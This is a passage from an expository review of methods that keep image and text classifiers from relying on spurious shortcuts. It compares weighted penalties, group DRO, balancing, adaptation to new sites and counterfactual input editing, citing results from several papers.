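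These figures are not comparable with those of Makar and colleagues, who built a different bird dataset and used a different test. But they set a high standard for a method that requires the same labels, and a direct comparison would have been easy to interpret. Researchers still use group DRO as a baseline. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that it noticeably improved average group accuracy on most datasets, although two newer methods usually gained more.

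Makar and colleagues also constructed the correlations in both of the original experiments. They chose the background behind each bird, and they linked sex to pneumonia by leaving out healthy women. If they chose these women at random, the omission changes the number of X-rays of healthy women but not what those X-rays look like. The shift then has exactly the form the theory assumes, with a single shortcut already identified and labelled. This is a sensible way to test whether the training procedure works as intended. However, a move to another hospital could change the scanners, the mix of ages and the severity of the pneumonia as well as the proportion of women, and neither experiment tests the method under several such changes at once.

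## How later work used and tested the idea

### Several shortcuts, or an unknown one

Both original experiments tested the method on a single known shortcut with a binary label. A hospital is more likely to have dozens of recorded facts about each patient and scan, without knowing which of them affect the image. Zheng and Makar extended the method to this situation in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (2022).

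Zheng and Makar use the example of diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Camera quality changes how a photograph looks, so it can act as a shortcut. High sugar intake also predicts the disease, but it probably affects the photograph only through the disease, so it gives a classifier no separate signal to use. They show that it is enough to make the diagnosis independent of the variables that directly affect the image. This greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Twelve two-valued labels have 4,096 combinations, most of which would contain few or no images, whereas two labels have only four.

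To find the relevant variables, they apply two tests to each auxiliary label:

1. If the label is unrelated to the diagnosis once all the other auxiliary labels are known, they drop it.
2. If the label is still related to the image once the diagnosis and the other auxiliary labels are known, they keep it.

Such tests are weak on high-dimensional data such as images, so Zheng and Makar train a network to predict all the auxiliary labels from the image and use its predictions in place of the image in the second test.

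They then train the classifier with weights and a penalty, both adapted to handle several labels of any type. To get the weights, they shuffle the main labels and train a second classifier to distinguish shuffled from real combinations of labels. This classifier's odds that a combination is shuffled estimate the same weights that Makar and colleagues get by counting. They replace the MMD with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel measure of dependence that does not require two groups to compare.

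In a bird experiment with 12 auxiliary labels, only the background and black patches imitating camera faults affected the images. The procedure picked exactly those two labels in all 10 simulations, but in only one of 10 when it tested the raw images. When both correlations were reversed, the full method had the highest AUROC, beating a version that penalised dependence on all 12 labels. Standard training had no advantage even when the training correlations still held. This odd result also appeared in the original X-ray results.

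The retina experiment had a single artificial shortcut and five grades of disease:

| Training method | AUROC, correlation reversed | AUROC, no correlation | AUROC, same correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and penalty | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Weights only | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Standard training | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Zheng and Makar write that their approach "vastly outperforms" the others under the most severe shift. The numbers do not clearly support this. The standard error of the 0.72 is 0.026, so the lead over standard training is only about one standard error. (The table's caption calls these figures standard deviations. If that is correct, the lead is more than three standard errors.)

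The selection step can only choose from the labels it has. In 2023 Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied what happens when one shortcut has a label and another does not. They pasted cars onto urban or country backgrounds and put a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside each car. The task was to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country ones, such as trucks. The background and the object each matched the car in 95% of training pictures. This table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, compared with pictures mixed as in training:

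| Training method | Only the background is unusual | Only the object is unusual | Both are unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When given labels for only one shortcut, group DRO and three other methods that use shortcut labels became more vulnerable to the other shortcut. Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one shortcut amplifies the other, but part of the effect may have a simpler cause. When only the object is misleading, the background still indicates the right answer and partly offsets the object's influence. A classifier that ignores the background loses this benefit, even if it relies on the object no more than before. This would also explain why every method given labels for one shortcut did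 better than standard training when both cues were misleading.

Li and colleagues did not test the weighted penalty, but Makar and colleagues' theory does not guarantee that it would work in this case. Balancing the backgrounds leaves the object correlated with the car, so the best predictor for the balanced data still uses the object.

A developer may also label the wrong thing. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Balancing the data by sex did not help, because the model was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which men and women had in different proportions. Alloula and colleagues reproduced this pattern in three image datasets and one text dataset. In each, a shortcut matched the main label in 95% of one group and 80% of another.

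Balancing the combinations of shortcut and main label improved performance on unbiased data. Balancing on the group alone made performance worse in 10 of 16 experiments. It did not even help the worse-off group, whose accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 70.5% with no correction and 77.9% after balancing on the shortcut and main label.

Alloula and colleagues explain this by how closely each choice of groups can recover the unbiased distribution. They measure the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Balancing on shortcut and label reduced it from 0.527 to 0.113, while balancing on group and label left it unchanged. Across all the choices they tried, performance was better when the divergence was smaller, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.97 in absolute value. However, most of the divergences were close to either 0.113 or 0.527, so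 the correlations mainly reflect whether the chosen groups captured the shortcut.

### Balancing with and without a penalty

The weights require only a count of label pairs, whereas the penalty requires a kernel and two more settings. Idrissi and colleagues (2022) proposed an even simpler method, discarding examples until every combination of labels is equally common and then training in the standard way. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, report that this often does about as well as group DRO. But it can waste a lot of data. On Li and colleagues' cars, balancing both shortcuts keeps only about 1% of the training pictures, and accuracy on the training mix fell from 97.6% to 71.1%.

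In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) provide the most direct recent comparison of balancing and penalties. They test a combination similar to that of Makar and colleagues, whom they do not cite. Their networks reduce each image to four numbers, two to predict the disease and two to predict the shortcut. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the two pairs. For balancing, they train more often on the rarer combinations of disease and shortcut.

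One task was to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in CheXpert X-rays, with sex as the shortcut. The other was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in retinal scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. Disease and shortcut matched in 95% of training images, and Müller and Berens then reversed the correlation:

| Training method | AUROC, chest X-rays | AUROC, retinal scans |
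|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Balancing | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Balancing and distance-correlation penalty | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Distance correlation and mutual information both measure dependence, and both are zero only when the variables are independent. Adding the distance-correlation penalty to balancing gained 0.01 on the X-rays, far less than the variation between training runs. On the retinal scans, it gained 0.08 and made the results much more consistent.

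The penalty also made the patient's sex harder to recover from the disease numbers, an effect not reflected in the X-ray scores. After balancing alone, a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex 67% of the time. With the penalty added, this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The difference could matter if somebody later reused the representation for another task.

The distance-correlation penalty failed on X-rays when used alone, which fits Makar and colleagues' argument that a penalty without weights conflicts with accuracy on correlated data. But the mutual-information penalty, also used alone, did as well as balancing, so this conflict need not prevent good results. It took 52 minutes to converge on the X-rays, compared with three minutes for balancing plus distance correlation.

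Müller and Berens also tried an MMD penalty, which did poorly. Combined with balancing, it reached 0.77 on the X-rays, lower than balancing alone. Their penalty compares the distribution of the disease numbers with that of the shortcut numbers. Those distributions could be identical even if the two pairs of numbers were always equal, and so completely dependent. Makar and colleagues' penalty instead compares the distribution of the same representation between images with and without the shortcut, so this result is not evidence against it.

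A penalty's usefulness also depends on the causal graph. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot, D'Amour and colleagues, 2024) extends Proposition 1 to other graphs. It proves that training on balanced data gives the best risk-invariant predictor if, in those data, the stable features contain everything in the input that helps to predict the label and are independent of the shortcut within each class.

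To see what happens when the conditions fail, they trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, with coloured noise at the top of each image as the shortcut. They balanced the data, tested on images without the correlation, and then added a within-class MMD penalty:

| Structure of the data | Accuracy after balancing | Accuracy in the worst group | Effect of adding the penalty |
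|---|---|---|---|
| One separate shortcut | 88.0% | 83.6% | Little change |
| A second, unlabelled shortcut | 64.7% | 55.5% | Worst group falls to chance level |
| Colour depends on both digit and shortcut | 67.2% | 0.0% | Worst group improves markedly |

In the first row, which matches the graph that Makar and colleagues assume, the penalty gave almost no benefit beyond balancing. But these are simple images, and the original theory predicts the largest benefit where data are scarce. In the second row, the penalty probably made the network rely more on the unlabelled shortcut, which resembles what Li and colleagues found with their cars.

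Combining the two methods can also do harm when the input causes the label. Suppose half of all product reviews are detailed and half are positive, independently of each other. Readers find 90% of reviews helpful if they are both detailed and positive, 50% if only one, and 10% if neither. Weighting the data to make helpfulness independent of positivity also changes the share of detailed reviews, to about 40% of positive reviews and 60% of negative ones. A penalty that requires the same representation for positive and negative reviews would then make the model discard useful information about detail, although the penalty would have been harmless on the original data. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed the problem on Amazon reviews with an artificial shortcut, where models trained on balanced data did worse than models trained on the original data at similar penalty strengths.

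### Adapting to new data instead of ignoring the shortcut

When a bird is too blurred to identify, a risk-invariant classifier can only guess. At a site where 90% of waterbirds appear on land and 90% of landbirds on water, a classifier that used this pattern could label such birds correctly 90% of the time.

Sun and colleagues, again including D'Amour, try to capture this benefit. Their method assumes that images within each combination of labels look the same everywhere, and that only the frequencies of the combinations change. It has three steps:

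1. Train a model to predict the main and auxiliary labels together, and adjust its probabilities so that they match observed frequencies.
2. Estimate how common each combination is at the new site from unlabelled images. Starting from the training frequencies, classify the images, average the predicted probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeat until they settle.
3. Multiply the probability of each combination by its new frequency divided by its training frequency. Rescale the results to sum to one, then add up the probabilities for each main label.

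Sun and colleagues varied the correlation between the shortcut and the label at test time, on coloured digits and on CheXpert. Standard training got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while invariant models performed at roughly the same level throughout. The adapted models did better than the invariant ones when the correlation was strong in either direction, because the shortcut then helped predict the label.

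Sun and colleagues' approach still depends on Proposition 1. A network that overfits to the shortcut may never learn the stable features and would then be hard to adapt, so they first train theirs towards a balanced distribution. They also need a sample of images from each new site, which invariant training does not require.

A hospital might refuse to let a diagnosis depend on a patient's sex even if that would make the diagnosis more accurate, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that using such information may be forbidden. Makar and D'Amour prove that the best risk-invariant predictor also satisfies equalized odds, so a hospital that wants both properties does not have to choose between them. In their X-ray experiments, the weighted penalty came closer to equalized odds than the within-class penalty did, even though the within-class penalty targets equalized odds directly.

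### Removing a shortcut without retraining

All these methods need access to the model's training, or at least to labelled training data. Someone who uses a large language model that another organisation trained usually has neither. In October 2026, Matton and colleagues, including Makar, adapted the causal approach to this case. They keep the graph and the target, which is the best prediction from the stable features alone, but change the input instead of the model.

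For each text, an editor produces one version for every possible value of the shortcut and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. If the shortcut is gender, for example, the editor changes the names and pronouns in a biography. The language model classifies each version, and the method takes a weighted average of the answers. Because the average covers every value of the shortcut, it does not depend on which value the original text contained, provided the weights do not either.

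The correct weights follow from the law of total probability:

P(Y=1 | X*) = Σₛ P(s | X*) · P(Y=1 | X*, s)

The last term comes from the model's answer to each edited version. The weight P(s | X*) is how often shortcut value s appeared with content like X* in training. The user cannot observe this frequency, so Matton and colleagues estimate it from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text. This works only if those probabilities reflect the same training data as the model's classifications, and if the edits leave every version equally natural.

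Equal weights are a simpler option. By the log-odds formula, each shortcut value shifts the log-odds by a constant, so an equal average ranks the examples in the same order as the ideal predictor and has the same AUROC. However, its probabilities can be wrong. With a two-valued shortcut that matches the label 95% of the time, an example whose probability should be 90% gets 66%, and one that should get 70% gets 54%. Matton and colleagues use three checks on unlabelled data to choose between the two kinds of weight.

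They tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of it. In the other, the model told attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. Some of the models had extra training, or fine-tuning, on data where the shortcut was strongly correlated with the label. The test data reversed that correlation:

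| Task and fine-tuning | AUROC, original text | AUROC, averaged edits | AUROC, fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all tokens | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, label only | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics, none | 0.11 | 0.61 | – |
| Occupation, all tokens | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Occupation, label only | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Occupation, none | 0.76 | 0.79 | – |

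An AUROC of 0.06 means the model ranked nearly every pair of solutions in the wrong order, because it followed the user's opinion. Editing removed most of this error. The result of 0.11 without fine-tuning is particularly relevant in practice, since nobody had trained those models on the artificial correlation. Averaging raised that AUROC to 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the best existing method, but 0.61 is still poor because removing the shortcut cannot make a model good at checking mathematics.

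The mathematics task is also unusually easy to edit, because the opinion is a separate sentence that a simple rule can replace. Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus to edit the biographies. Many shortcuts are harder to isolate, and Zheng and Makar had earlier noted that faithful edits are impossible for most data. Editing also requires someone to decide what a biography would look like if its subject were of another gender, a question that risk invariance avoids.

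The user must still know the shortcut and all its possible values, and run the model once for each value. The more refined weights also require the probabilities of the input tokens, so users must use equal weights if they can only access the model through an interface that doesn't provide those probabilities.

### Which parts later authors have used

Later papers by Makar, D'Amour and their co-authors have used the theory more than the penalty. Schrouff and colleagues generalised Proposition 1, Sun and colleagues based their training objective on it, and Matton and colleagues tried to recover the predictor they took from it. Makar and D'Amour trained new networks with the weighted penalty, and Zheng and Makar trained theirs with a generalised form of it.

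The papers by Li and colleagues, Alloula and colleagues, and Müller and Berens share no authors with the original paper. None of the three groups used the original paper's weighted penalty, so their results are evidence about balancing and related penalties but do not replicate the original experiments.
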